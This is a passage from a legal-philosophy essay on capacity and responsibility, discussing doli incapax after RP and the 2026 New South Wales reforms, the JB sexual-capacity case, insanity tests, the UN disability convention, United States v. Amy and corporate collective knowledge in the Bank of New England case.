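This test requires a child to know that an act is morally wrong, not just naughty. If he knows this, the law can hold him responsible even if he has no idea which offence he is committing. RP's lawyers argued that he had to understand the particular wrong behind the offence, which was interfering sexually with a child, but the judges disagreed.

The trial judge found that RP probably had very low intelligence, but convicted him because of how he had behaved. RP had used force, covered his brother's mouth, continued although his brother was crying, stopped when an adult came home, and told his brother to say nothing. An appeal court upheld the convictions for both assaults. The High Court overturned them, and all five judges agreed on the result.

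Four of the judges, writing together, reasoned that children often hide things they know are only naughty, so RP's secrecy did not prove he knew his conduct was worse than that. He must have seen his brother's distress, but the judges would not assume that a boy of his age understood that hurting a younger sibling was a serious wrong. He had also used a condom, which they thought strongly suggested that he had seen sexual material or been abused himself. The prosecution did not call his father or anyone else to describe his upbringing, and it offered no evidence of how he was doing at school. The only expert reports were written when he was seventeen and eighteen, and one recorded an IQ between 70 and 79.

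The fifth judge, Stephen Gageler, thought the condom proved nothing either way. He accepted that RP knew he would be punished if anyone found out, but had a reasonable doubt about whether RP understood how wrong his conduct was by normal adult standards. In Gageler's view, RP may have been like Holmes's bad man, who knows what will get him into trouble. That knowledge is normally enough for an adult to be guilty, but a child must also know that adults regard the act as seriously wrong, even if he disagrees.

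The four judges may have been wrong about what eleven-year-olds understand. Judith Smetana reported in 1981 that preschool children treated hitting and stealing as worse than breaking nursery rules, and as wrong even without a rule against them. Most eleven-year-old boys probably know that it is seriously wrong to force a crying child to do something. But the court had to decide about this boy, who had limited intelligence and perhaps a history of abuse, and the prosecution had left out the evidence most likely to settle the question.

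The English lawyer Glanville Williams raised a different objection in the 1950s. He pointed out that the worse a child's moral standards are, the more the presumption protects him from correction. The judges replied that correction in RP's case meant conviction for an offence with a maximum sentence of 25 years and a place on an offenders' register. That is a good reason not to convict a child who didn't understand, but it leaves open who will help him or protect his brother.

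### New South Wales changes the evidence

The judgment seems to have had a large effect. The NSW Government's *Minns Labor Government to strengthen doli incapax test* reports what it describes as a collapse in the conviction rate for children aged ten to thirteen, from 76% in 2015–16 to 16% in 2022–23. The figures don't show whether prosecutors are now failing to prove what many of these children knew or courts previously convicted children without proper proof.

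New South Wales asked a former judge and a former deputy police commissioner, Bellew and Loy, to examine the doli incapax rule. In *Review of the operation of doli incapax in NSW for children*, they considered both the test and ways of keeping children out of court. They made seven recommendations, including putting the High Court's test into a statute and giving police more training, according to LSJ's *Results of the review into doli incapax provide seven key recommendations*.

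Parliament did so, and the change took effect on 1 March 2026. The Law Society of NSW's *Youth justice reforms* (2026) sets out the new text. The prosecution must still prove beyond reasonable doubt that the child knew the conduct was seriously wrong in a moral sense, and a court must not infer this merely from the fact that the child did it. The court must consider the conduct, the surrounding circumstances, the child's intellectual and moral development and education, and the environment in which the child grew up, as far as it knows about them. It may also rely on the conduct and circumstances alone to find that the child knew, "without or despite" other evidence of the child's development.

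Because of these last words, a judge could now convict a boy like RP without hearing anything about his home or school, provided the way he acted left no reasonable doubt about what he knew. The statute gives planning, bringing equipment and taking steps to avoid detection as examples of relevant circumstances. The test is still whether the child had the required knowledge, whereas the law on red lights requires only that drivers stop. But courts can now rely more heavily on conduct as evidence of that knowledge, and children may hide an act because they fear punishment without understanding why adults would punish it.

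The Aboriginal Legal Service's *Doli Incapax Position Statement* argued that a statute should go no further than *RP*, and that prosecutors should have to prove that the child actually knew the act was wrong, not just that the child could have known. Queensland uses the weaker test of whether the child had the capacity to know, which the High Court considered in a 2023 case described in Bar News' *Capacity to know that the act was morally wrong* (2023). A thirteen-year-old who could have understood that fare dodging was wrong, but never thought about it, might be guilty in Queensland but not in New South Wales.

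Brennan (2025) reported in *Advocates warn more children will be 'churned through the system'* that critics also fear the reform will bring more children into the courts. The government is trying to address this by making it easier for police to send a child to a programme instead of to court. Children previously had to admit an offence to qualify, but under the new rules they will only need to not deny it. Those rules had not yet started when the test changed. They would help with Williams's problem, because a child could get treatment without a conviction. The Attorney General must review the new test after eighteen months.

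Some places rely more on a minimum age, which avoids assessing each child. Governments disagree about what that age should be. The Northern Territory raised its minimum from ten to twelve and then lowered it again, according to BOCSAR, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. England and Wales abolished the presumption in 1998 and kept a minimum of ten. The government has now reopened that minimum for debate in a white paper, according to The Justice Gap's *Ministers to look at age of criminal responsibility*. Scotland's minimum is twelve, and the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child recommends fourteen. A higher minimum would protect children like RP more reliably than a test of knowledge, but it would also protect children who fully understood what they were doing.

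### What JB did not understand

The UK Supreme Court's *A Local Authority v JB* (2021) concerned a 38-year-old man, JB, who has autism and brain damage from severe epilepsy. He lived in supported housing, and a carer went with him whenever he was out. He badly wanted a sexual partner, and staff and doctors had recorded many occasions when he touched women or pursued women with learning disabilities. One psychologist thought there would be a high risk of sexual assault if he returned without support to a club for people with learning disabilities.

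JB knew how sex works, how to avoid pregnancy and disease, and that he was free to refuse, but he did not seem to understand the other person's consent. He maintained in every session with the psychologist that a woman who had agreed to sex could not change her mind once it had begun. He also said he could not tell whether women were flirting or just being cheerful.

The local authority that looked after him asked a court whether he had the capacity to decide about sex. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, a court begins by assuming that an adult can make her own decisions. Whoever disagrees must show on the balance of probabilities that she can't. Under section 3, a person is unable to make a decision if she is unable to do any one of these four things:

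- understand the information relevant to the decision;
- retain that information;
- use or weigh it in making the decision;
- communicate the decision, by speech, sign language or any other means.

The inability must also result from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. The Act makes the test for capacity easier to pass. A person counts as understanding if she can follow a simple explanation, perhaps with pictures, and she only needs to remember the information for a short time. Others must take all practicable steps to help her decide before treating her as unable to. A foolish decision does not by itself show that she lacks capacity.

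The first judge held that JB had capacity, because a partner's consent was not part of the information he needed in order to *consent* to sex. The Court of Appeal disagreed. JB wanted to start sexual relationships, so the court asked instead whether he could decide to *engage in* them. The Supreme Court accepted this wording, under which the relevant information includes the fact that the other person must be able to consent and must consent before and throughout sex.

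JB's lawyers argued that the Act was meant to protect him and that protecting the public was the role of the criminal law. The judges replied that the information relevant to a decision includes its foreseeable consequences, such as harm to others and prison for JB. His lawyers also objected that sex has more to do with instinct than analysis, so it was unfair to expect an autistic man to reason about it. The judges answered that everyone who has sex has to think about whether the other person is consenting. JB had to know only that the other person must be able to consent and must do so throughout, not the legal definition of consent.

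This seems right, though JB has two difficulties. He misunderstands the rule about consent, because he believes a woman cannot change her mind, and he fails to notice when the rule applies, because he has trouble telling flirting from friendliness. A man with only the second difficulty could ask his partner directly. The psychologist thought JB might learn simple rules, such as shaking a stranger's hand instead of hugging her, but that subtle signals were much harder to teach. Therapists would therefore do well to start with the rule about consent, which is easier to state than the many ways people show consent.

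On the evidence available, JB could not make the decision for himself. But the lower courts had not fully examined the question, so the Supreme Court sent the case back without making a final declaration. If an adult cannot manage his money, someone else can manage it for him, but the Act forbids anyone to consent to sex on another person's behalf. A man who lacks this capacity therefore cannot lawfully have a sexual relationship unless he gains it. The local authority had arranged therapy to help JB do so.

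The same lack of understanding can have opposite effects in the two kinds of law. RP went free because prosecutors could not prove that he understood, but JB faced restrictions because he did not seem to understand. If JB assaulted someone, his misunderstanding might not excuse him. In a 2013 case about a man with delusions, the Court of Appeal held that a mistaken belief in consent must be reasonable by ordinary standards, unless the defendant is legally insane. It left open what should happen to a defendant who cannot read social signals. One court could therefore find that a man is unable to decide about sex for himself, and another could still convict him of sexual assault.

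### Knowing and controlling

Courts applying the insanity defence ask much the same question about adults as they ask about children under the presumption, except that they assume adults are sane. The defence's best-known form comes from the trial of Daniel M'Naghten, who in 1843 shot Edward Drummond, the prime minister's secretary, under the delusion that the governing party was persecuting him. A jury acquitted M'Naghten, and after a public outcry the House of Lords asked the judges to explain the law.

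The judges answered that a defendant has the defence if, because of a defect of reason from disease of the mind, he did not know what he was doing or did not know that it was wrong. For example, a man does not know what he is doing if he strikes his neighbour with an axe believing he is chopping firewood. If he knows he is killing his neighbour but believes God has ordered it, he may not know that it is wrong.

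Courts disagree about what "wrong" means here. In *R v Windle* (1952), a man who had poisoned his wife told the police that he supposed they would hang him for it. The English court held that this defeated the defence because he knew that killing her was illegal. In the same year, Australia's High Court held in *Stapleton v The Queen* that the defence depends on whether the defendant could know that the act was wrong by the standards of reasonable people. The judges in *RP* compared their test with the *Stapleton* test because both concern moral wrongness rather than illegality.

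The M'Naghten test does not cover self-control. In 1962 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, proposed a broader test in section 4.01 of its *Model Penal Code*. Under this test, a defendant is not responsible if mental disease or defect leaves him without substantial capacity either to appreciate that his conduct is criminal or wrongful, or to conform his conduct to the law. "Appreciate" suggests more than the ability to recite a rule, since a man might say that killing is wrong without any sense of why it matters. "Substantial" means that the defendant need not have lost either capacity completely.

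Many American states adopted the test, but it became unpopular after 1982, when a jury acquitted John Hinckley of trying to kill President Ronald Reagan. Congress removed the part about control from federal law in 1984, partly because psychiatrists cannot reliably distinguish an impulse a person could not resist from one he simply did not resist. Lawyers sometimes suggest asking whether the defendant would have committed the crime with a police officer standing beside him. But someone with a powerful compulsion may be able to wait until the officer leaves, just as an alcoholic may wait until the shops open.

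The legal scholar Stephen Morse thinks a separate test of control is unnecessary. In his view, people who seem unable to control themselves are better described as unable to think rationally about what they are doing, and a test of rationality can excuse them. This approach works well for someone in a psychotic state, but less well for someone who understands his reasons for stopping, agrees with them and still can't stop.

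| Test | What the person must know or understand | Is control of conduct required? | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption for children in New South Wales | That the act was seriously wrong in a moral sense | No | Prosecution must prove knowledge beyond reasonable doubt |
| Queensland's test for children | Only needs the capacity to know that the act was wrong | No | Prosecution must prove capacity beyond reasonable doubt |
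| Mental Capacity Act, section 3 | The relevant information, which the person must also retain, use or weigh | Only in being able to use the information and communicate a decision | Whoever denies capacity must disprove it on the balance of probabilities |
| M'Naghten | What he was doing, and that it was wrong | No | In England, the defendant must prove insanity on the balance of probabilities |
| *Model Penal Code*, section 4.01 | Needs substantial capacity to appreciate that the conduct was criminal or wrongful | Yes, substantial capacity to conform to the law | Varies between American states |

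Some legislatures require even less. Kansas excuses a mentally ill defendant only if his illness meant he lacked the intent the crime requires. The US Supreme Court upheld this rule in *Kahler v. Kansas* (2020). A man who means to kill is therefore guilty there even if he sincerely believes that killing is his moral duty. His illness can still reduce his sentence.

### Capacity and a fair opportunity

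In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), H. L. A. Hart justified requiring both knowledge and control by arguing that it is unfair to punish people unless, when they acted, they had the normal capacities for obeying the law and a fair opportunity to use them. He described these as the capacities to understand what rules require, to deliberate and decide about them, and to keep to those decisions. A person may have all three and still lack the opportunity, like a driver who understands the rule about red lights and would have stopped at one if he had not had a sudden heart attack.

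Hart's principle implies that M'Naghten's test excuses too few people, because a man who knows that an act is wrong but cannot stop himself is no better able to obey than a man who doesn't know. The principle also explains why the judges in *RP* wanted to hear about the boy's home. If adults had abused him and taught him that abuse was normal, he had less opportunity to learn otherwise. The requirement to help someone like JB before deciding that he lacks capacity has a similar basis, since teaching can give him an opportunity he would not otherwise have.

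The social scientist Barbara Wootton thought criminal courts should stop asking such questions before conviction. She argued that no one can tell whether an offender could have controlled himself, and that a court should first establish what he did, then decide what would prevent him from doing it again. Her first point is serious, because everyone who breaks a rule has failed to obey it, and experts can only infer from other evidence whether that person could have obeyed it.

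Hart replied that when the law punishes only people who could have obeyed, anyone with normal abilities can avoid punishment by choosing to obey. People value this control, and they would lose it under Wootton's system because the state could intervene whenever they caused harm, even through an accident or a seizure. His reply justifies keeping excuses for serious crimes, even if courts sometimes apply them wrongly. It is less persuasive for parking fines, where the penalty is small and an inquiry into the driver's mind would cost more than the fine.

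### Cards and puppets

The *Model Penal Code* assumes that a person can know a rule and still be unable to follow it. Experiments with young children offer some evidence that this happens. In *An Age-Related Dissociation Between Knowing Rules and Using Them* (1996), Philip Zelazo, Douglas Frye and Tanja Rapus studied a card-sorting game that psychologists still use.

In the standard version, a child sees two trays, one marked with a blue rabbit and the other with a red boat. She gets cards showing red rabbits or blue boats, so each card matches one tray by colour and the other by shape. She first sorts about six cards by colour, putting the red rabbits with the red boat. The experimenter then tells her they are now playing the shape game, in which rabbits go with the rabbit and boats with the boat, and repeats these rules before each card. To pass, she usually has to sort at least five of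 the next six cards correctly.

Most three-year-olds go on sorting by colour, while most five-year-olds switch to shape. Yet the younger children often seem to know the new rule. When the experimenter asks where rabbits go in the shape game, a three-year-old may point to the correct tray, then put a red rabbit in the other one. Zelazo and his colleagues found that children did this even when they had sorted only one card by the first rule.

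Yuko Munakata and Benjamin Yerys questioned this interpretation in *All Together Now* (2001). The question "where do rabbits go?" mentions only shape, but a card with a red rabbit also has a colour that would put it in the other pile in the colour game. When the researchers asked questions that mentioned both, such as where a *red* rabbit goes in the shape game, children did about as badly as they did at sorting. Perhaps the children didn't know the rule well enough to use it when there was a conflict. A review of 69 reports by Sabine Doebel and Zelazo (2015) found that children switched rules more often when experimenters drew attention to the conflict between them.

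The criticism weakens the claim that the children had full knowledge and lacked only control. It also supports Morse, who would expect an apparent failure of control to involve some failure of thought. But it doesn't help a court that uses a simple test of knowledge. A defendant may correctly tell a psychiatrist that stealing is wrong, yet be unable to use that answer when strongly tempted to steal. Adults can also have this problem. The neuropsychologist Brenda Milner found that some adults with frontal lobe damage kept sorting cards wrongly even though they could say they were doing so. An examiner testing whether someone can follow a rule should therefore use cases that involve a conflict, and observe what the person does as well as what she says.

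In *The Sources of Normativity* (2008), Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello studied how two- and three-year-olds enforce rules. In two studies, an experimenter taught each child a simple game, such as "daxing", in which a player used a stick to push a block into a gutter. A puppet, operated by a second experimenter, then asked to join in and made a mistake. In a control condition, the puppet made the same movement in a setting where it was not a mistake.

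Both age groups objected to the puppet or tried to teach it more often when the movement broke the rules. The two-year-olds might only protest, while the three-year-olds were more likely to explain how the game ought to go. The movement was the same in both conditions, so surprise at it cannot explain why the children objected more in one than the other. They also gained nothing obvious by correcting the puppet. These results are close to the evidence missing from the chimpanzee experiments.

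A three-year-old may therefore treat a rule as a standard for other people before she can reliably switch to a new rule herself. The comparison is rough, because the studies tested different children on different games. The children may also have wanted to please the adult who taught them, but they could still have seen the puppet's action as a mistake. Still, the results make it doubtful that accepting a rule, in Hart's sense, is the last step in learning to follow one. Accepting a rule also does not make a child criminally responsible. A child who scolds a puppet for cheating may still take her brother's biscuit a few minutes later, and a sensible legal system would not prosecute her for it.

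### The case against testing capacity

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, challenges the use of capacity tests for adults. Under Article 12, people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life, and states must give them access to the support they may need to exercise it. The committee that monitors the treaty interpreted this strictly in its *General Comment No. 1* (2014), which uses "legal capacity" in the wide sense, covering both holding and exercising rights.

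The committee distinguishes legal capacity from mental capacity, meaning a person's skill at making decisions, and argues that legal capacity must not depend on mental capacity. In *JB*, the UK Supreme Court described three approaches to capacity. Under an outcome approach, capacity depends on whether the decision is sensible; under a status approach, on a characteristic such as age or diagnosis; and under a functional approach, on whether the person can understand and make the decision. The Mental Capacity Act broadly takes the functional approach, which many lawyers regard as the fairest, but the committee rejects all three.

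Its argument against the functional approach is roughly this:

1. People's decision-making skills vary, and depend partly on their circumstances and the help they get.
2. Courts use functional tests mainly against people with disabilities, although other people also misunderstand information and weigh it badly.
3. The tests assume that an assessor can accurately judge what is going on in another person's mind.
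4. When someone fails, she loses the right to equal recognition before the law.
5. States should therefore stop letting others decide for disabled adults in their supposed best interests, and should help them to make their own decisions.

The committee says that if people still can't find out what a person wants after significant efforts, they should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences. For a woman with advanced dementia, this might mean asking what she used to enjoy and believe, rather than what her doctor thinks is best for her.

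JB's lawyers relied on Article 12 in the Supreme Court. The judges answered that the requirement to understand consent applied to everyone, so the law did not set a separate standard for disabled people. They also declined to decide whether Britain had broken a treaty that Parliament had not made part of domestic law. 39 Essex Chambers' *A Local Authority v JB* identifies the underlying question as whether everyone should be able to understand a partner's consent. If so, it seems fair to expect JB to understand it.

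But this answers only half of the complaint, because failing the same standard has different consequences for people with and without an impairment. Suppose a man without any impairment also believes that a woman cannot withdraw her consent. The Act does not apply to him, because his misunderstanding doesn't come from an impairment of the mind or brain. The state normally waits for evidence that he poses a risk or has committed an offence. JB can lose the freedom to have any sexual relationship before that, because he has a diagnosis as well as the misunderstanding.

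A defender of the Act could reply that the other man can probably correct his belief if he tries, whereas JB may be unable to without help, so a warning or a threat of prison is less likely to work on JB. This is a fair reason to treat them differently, but it supports giving JB more help as well as restricting him. A court could also use a sexual risk order, which can restrict anyone whose sexual behaviour creates a risk of harm, with or without a disability. The Supreme Court did not think the existence of these orders made consent irrelevant under the Act, but using them would avoid the appearance that only disabled people have to pass a test before they may have sex.

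Others object to the committee's whole proposal. Melvyn Freeman and colleagues argued in *Reversing Hard Won Victories in the Name of Human Rights* (2015) that it could harm the people it is supposed to protect. Someone in a severe psychotic episode might refuse treatment and lose her health or even her life if no one could ever decide for her. Supporters reply that disabled people have suffered greatly from decisions that others made for their own good, and that support often works if it begins early enough. A woman who has such episodes can write down while she is well what she wants doctors to do when she is ill, but not everyone plans ahead.

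It is also unclear how different the committee's alternative is. If a man in a coma has never said what he wants, whoever interprets his will must in practice make the decision for him. A person's wishes may also conflict, as when a woman with anorexia wants to live but refuses all food. The psychiatrist George Szmukler suggests giving priority to her will, meaning her deeper and more lasting commitments, over a preference of the moment. But someone has to decide which of her wishes are lasting commitments and which are momentary preferences, and that looks much like assessing whether she can weigh her reasons.

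The strict view also affects criminal law. In 2009 the UN's human rights office said that equal legal capacity requires states to abolish defences based on mental disability and to ask instead about each defendant's state of mind under rules that apply to everyone. A man who hurt someone while believing he was chopping firewood could still argue that he did not mean to hurt anyone. But a woman who meant to kill because she believed God had commanded it might have no defence, as in Kansas. A state could avoid this by excusing anyone who could not understand that an act was wrong, whatever the cause. That rule would be neutral about disability, but it would keep the capacity test that the committee wants to remove.

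A better reform might be to keep the functional test but drop the requirement of an impairment. The Essex Autonomy Project, a research group at the University of Essex, concluded in 2014 that this requirement in the Mental Capacity Act discriminates against disabled people, but that the treaty allows some decisions to be made on a person's behalf. Without the requirement, a court could protect someone who cannot make a decision because of, say, extreme grief or pressure from a relative. But officials might start to assess anyone whose choices they disliked. The Act's protection for unwise decisions would then matter even more, and a court would have to insist on evidence that the person could not use the relevant information, not just that others thought the decision foolish.

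## An enslaved defendant and a bank: duties without rights, and persons without minds

Two federal cases test whether the ability to follow rules is enough to make someone a legal person, and whether a legal person needs that ability at all. In 1859 a court in Virginia held an enslaved woman named Amy answerable for a crime, although the law treated her as someone's property. Her case shows that a defendant can have every capacity a court might test for and still have almost no rights. In 1987 another court upheld a bank's conviction for wilfully breaking a rule, although a bank has no brain with which to understand rules.

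### Amy and the stolen letter

In the Virginia Circuit Court's *United States v. Amy* (1859), prosecutors accused Amy of stealing a letter from the post office at Union Furnace. A federal statute of 1825 said that if "any person" stole a letter from the mail, the offender should go to prison for between two and ten years. A jury convicted her. John Howard, a lawyer acting for her owner, Samuel Hairston, did not dispute her guilt but asked for a new trial on the ground that a slave was not a "person" under the statute. His main argument went roughly like this:

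1. A criminal statute that mentions only "persons" applies to legal persons, who have rights and responsibilities.
2. Nobody has a legal obligation without having rights as well.
3. Every slave state treats a slave as a chattel, without any rights.
4. So a slave has no legal obligation to obey the statute, and "person" does not include her.

Howard accepted that enslaved people were human beings and that states could punish them. But he thought a state punished a slave the way a master would, not because she had broken an obligation. He compared such punishment to laws for killing dangerous animals. He added that prison could not take away Amy's liberty because she had none. He also argued that a jury of her peers would have to be twelve slaves, which he expected the judges to find absurd.

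Howard's second step is the reverse of Justice Peters's argument that Tommy the chimpanzee could not have rights without duties. Howard and Peters both overlooked Hohfeld's point that one person's right implies a duty in *someone else*. Amy's duty not to steal a letter matched the rights of the people who sent and received it, so it didn't depend on her having any rights.

Howard's argument would have kept Amy out of federal prison but not freed her. He told the court that she ought to be whipped and "sent about her business", and that imprisoning her would take Hairston's property without compensation. The prosecutor, John Gregory, answered that the judges only had to look at her to see that she was a person. He added that nobody claimed she was of unsound mind.

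### Taney's answer

Roger Taney, the Chief Justice of the United States, heard the motion because Supreme Court justices then sat in lower federal courts too. Two years earlier, in *Dred Scott v. Sandford*, he had ruled that Black Americans could not be citizens. He nevertheless held that Amy was a person under the statute. He reasoned that the Constitution called slaves "persons" in its clauses on the slave trade, on runaways and on how many representatives each state could have. He also reasoned that excluding slaves would defeat the statute's purpose, because a criminal could train a slave to rob the mail. The slave would go unpunished, and so would the criminal, since a slave could not testify against him.

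Taney wrote that a slave "is a person, and also property". Owners had rights over slaves as property, but slaves also had to obey the law as persons. The Federal Judicial Center's *Chief Justice Roger Brooke Taney, United States v. Amy (1859)* explains that under this view enslaved people had legal obligations, while only slaveholders had legal rights. Taney also rejected the claim for compensation. He reasoned that the government had to pay the owner if it forced a slave to work for it in wartime, because it was using her as property, but the Constitution did not require payment if it imprisoned her for a crime, because it was then dealing with her as a person.

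Taney was less sure about fines, which other parts of the statute imposed. A slave could not own money or make a contract to borrow it, so a court that kept her in prison until she paid might keep her there for life. He doubted that a court could lawfully imprison someone for failing to do what the law made impossible. This is close to Lon Fuller's principle that laws must not demand the impossible, but Taney applied this reasoning only to the fine, not to the laws that prevented her from owning anything.

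He did not ask what Amy understood. He assumed, as courts do with most adults, that she could obey the law, and he remarked that slaves feared prison as much as free people did. In *Bailey v. Poindexter* (1858), also in Virginia, the state's highest court invalidated a provision in a will that let enslaved people choose between freedom and slavery, because slaves had no legal capacity to choose. The law could therefore imprison an enslaved woman for choosing to steal a letter while denying that she could choose to be free, and nothing about her mind explains the difference.

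In Visa Kurki's terms, Amy had one important part of active personhood, criminal liability, and very little passive personhood. The criminal law gave enslaved people some protection against violence, but North Carolina's chief justice wrote in an 1858 case that this protection served public justice and granted them no civil rights. Amy was a legal person under John Salmond's definition, which requires only rights *or* duties. Kurki's bundle theory gives less reason to call her one, because she held so few of the relevant positions. On either definition, her ability to follow rules made her liable to punishment without giving her the rights of a free person.

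Taney's injustice to Amy didn't depend on her abilities, because it would have been just as wrong to enslave a newborn. So it can't be explained simply as a failure to draw the right conclusion from those abilities. Her case also limits what we can infer from Fuller's argument that governing people by rules commits a lawmaker to seeing them as responsible agents. Taney saw Amy as responsible enough to punish, but this didn't lead him to think she should be free.

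### Thirty-one withdrawals

James McDonough was a regular customer at one branch of the Bank of New England. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, he handed a teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in cash. Federal regulations required banks to report any cash transaction above $10,000 within fifteen days. The bank filed no reports on these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

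A jury convicted the bank on 31 counts of wilfully failing to file reports, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in *United States v. Bank of New England* (Judge Bownes, 1987). The failure was wilful only if the bank knew about the reporting requirement and intended to disobey it. Yet the same jury acquitted McDonough, and it acquitted two former head tellers, Carol Orlandella and Patricia Murphy, of helping the bank break the law.

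The trial judge had told the jury two ways it could find that the bank knew about the requirement. First, the bank knew whatever any single employee had learned in the course of her work. Second, under what lawyers call collective knowledge, the bank knew the sum of what all its employees had learned, so if one employee knew part of the requirement and another knew the rest, the bank knew all of it.

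Suppose one employee knows that the bank must report cash withdrawals above $10,000, and another knows that several cheques cashed together count as one withdrawal. A third hands a customer $12,000 for two cheques of $6,000 each. Someone who knew all three facts could easily work out that the bank must report this withdrawal, but if the employees never discuss it, none of them knows this. Under the judge's instruction, the bank still counts as knowing the rule that requires the report.

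The bank objected that this allowed the jury to convict it for poor internal communication, which is negligence and not a deliberate crime. Bownes replied that large companies divide knowledge among their employees, so a company should not escape liability just because no single employee knew all the facts. This is a good reason to require companies to share information internally. A bank can control how its employees share information, so it is responsible for this in a way that three strangers who happen to know three related facts are not. But Bownes's argument shows only that the bank *should* have known, and the statute required more than that.

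Collective knowledge was not enough for a conviction. The jury also had to find either that an employee had wilfully failed to file a report or that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties. There was evidence of both. A former teller, Simona Wong, testified that Murphy knew the withdrawals were reportable but on one occasion chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". Employees suspected that McDonough was a bookmaker. A May 1983 memo had told head tellers and branch managers to report multiple transactions that together exceeded $10,000 in a day, and an auditor had discussed the duty with both head tellers. The jury could therefore have convicted the bank without adding together what different employees knew, but juries don't give reasons, so we can't tell whether it did.

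### Scraps of innocent knowledge

The D.C. Circuit, another federal appeals court, was more critical of collective knowledge in *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010). The government had accused a contractor of claiming payment while knowingly breaking its promises about conflicts of interest. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *"Collective Knowledge" Rejected* (2010) reports that the court held that the government could not prove a guilty state of mind by piecing together "scraps of innocent knowledge" held by different officials. According to FindLaw's *US v. Science Apps. Int'l. Corp., No. 09-5385* (2010), the statute did not punish accidents or even negligent breaches of contract. The court vacated the judgment against the company.

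This was a civil case under a different statute, so it did not overturn Bownes's ruling. But its objection seems even stronger in criminal law, where a conviction condemns the defendant as well as costing it money. If two employees each innocently know half of a rule, combining what they know does not make either of them guilty, and it is hard to see how that alone could make their employer guilty.

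English judges have also been reluctant to combine the faults of several people. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. Several employees had made mistakes, but the manslaughter prosecution of the company failed because prosecutors could not show that any one sufficiently senior person was guilty. Parliament later passed the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, under which a court considers whether the way an organisation managed its activities caused a death through a gross breach of its duty of care. This resembles the American jury's question about flagrant indifference. The Act's test is better than adding up employees' knowledge because it depends on something the company did badly, such as ignoring warnings, and doesn't require attributing to the company a thought that nobody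 had.

### Policies on paper and in practice

The simplest account of how a company might follow a rule is attribution, on which a company does whatever its employees do on its behalf. Bownes relied on this when he wrote that a corporation's acts are simply those of its employees. Novelli and colleagues similarly observe that organisations rely on the cognitive skills of the humans who represent them. When a teller reads the regulation and files a report because it requires one, the bank follows the rule through her. But attribution alone doesn't explain how a company can follow a rule when each employee handles a small part of the task and none sees the whole.

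The American philosopher Peter French offered a fuller account in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). He argued that every company has an internal decision structure, which includes a chart of who may decide what, and procedures and policies that determine when a decision counts as the company's own. Suppose three directors vote to open a new branch. One wants to please the chairman, another wants a job near her home, and the third believes the branch will make money. If they follow the company's procedures and the decision fits its policy of expanding, French would say the company opened the branch intentionally and for a reason of its own.

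On French's view, a company can be a moral person because it can act intentionally. Chesterman (2026) writes in *From Slaves to Synths?* that such accounts have found more favour with theorists and sociologists than with legislators and judges. A practical difficulty is that a company's written policy may differ from its practice. Under the Bank of New England's branch manual, staff had to treat a customer's multiple transactions totalling $10,000 or more as one. On Wong's account, Murphy protected a good customer. If the manual settled the bank's policy, she acted against that policy and the bank did not intend what she did, but by the same reasoning any company could protect itself by printing a good manual.

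French's defenders can reply that the relevant policy is the one the company actually follows, and the trial judge did tell the jury to look at how the bank carried out its stated policies. This raises Kripke's problem about plus and quus again, because 31 missing reports fit more than one policy. The bank might have had a policy of sparing good customers, believed that several small cheques did not count, or had no policy and careless staff. But a jury can also consider memos, training, and what managers did when somebody pointed out a mistake.

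### Three votes on one report

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a well-organised group can be an agent, meaning that it has beliefs and aims and acts on them. Their argument starts from a problem with voting. Suppose a bank must report a large cash payment if it was a single transaction and the rule covers that type of customer, and not otherwise. A committee of three has to decide:

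| Member | Was it a single transaction? | Does the rule cover this customer? | Must the bank report it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cora | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent. Ann answers yes to both questions and concludes that the bank must report. Ben and Cora each answer no to one question and conclude that it need not. But the committee decides, by two votes to one each time, that it was a single transaction, that the rule covers the customer, and that the bank need not report. These three conclusions are inconsistent, because the first two together imply that the bank must report.

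Changing the voting method doesn't make the problem go away. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that every procedure for such linked questions must give up something if it has to meet these conditions:

- it accepts any consistent set of opinions from the members;
- it gives every member equal influence;
- it decides each question in the same way, using only the members' answers to that question;
- it always produces a complete and consistent set of answers.

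No procedure can meet all four conditions. A committee can, for example, give up the third by voting only on the two premises and drawing the conclusion that follows. It would then file the report, although Ben and Cora both think it unnecessary. Or it could vote only on the conclusion and not file, but no majority would support any reason for not filing, because two members think there was a single transaction and two think the rule covers the customer.

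List and Pettit conclude that counting members' opinions on a question does not always show what the group thinks about it. To be consistent, a group must sometimes adopt a view that most of its members reject. They think this makes it reasonable to treat the group as an agent with a mind of its own. The members' opinions and actions still produce everything the group does, and List and Pettit do not claim otherwise.

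### Who follows the rule?

A sceptic could accept the voting example and still say that only the members follow rules. Ann, Ben and Cora understand the questions and vote, and then one of them fills in the form. On this view, saying that the committee thinks something is just a convenient way to describe the result of their procedure.

The sceptic is right that the members do all the understanding. But if Ben sends the report, he does so because the committee's procedure requires it, not because he thinks the reporting rule does. To explain why he sends it, we have to mention the committee's conclusion that the rule requires it. It therefore makes sense to say that the company follows the reporting rule, while Ben follows the company's procedure.

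Pettit's account of humanoids suggests also testing whether a company notices and repairs its own mistakes, as someone who follows a rule tends to do. For example, an auditor might find missing reports, a manager might send them late, and the branch might change how it handles large withdrawals. A company that regularly does this has a good claim to be following the rule, even if every employee who worked there when the rule came in has since left. The Bank of New England had the auditor and the memo, but its staff filed no reports on McDonough for almost two years after the first charged withdrawal.

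The bank's conviction shows that a defendant can commit a crime that requires knowledge and intent without having a single mind that holds them. But people read the regulation, noticed McDonough's withdrawals and could have filed the reports, so the conviction doesn't show that such a crime requires no minds at all. If every employee and director resigned, the bank would still exist as a legal person and own its buildings, but it could not file a form until someone replaced them. Some of the positions in active personhood therefore require abilities, but the legal person can use those of its members and staff. Amy's case is almost the reverse, because she had the abilities herself and the law let others take most of the benefit.

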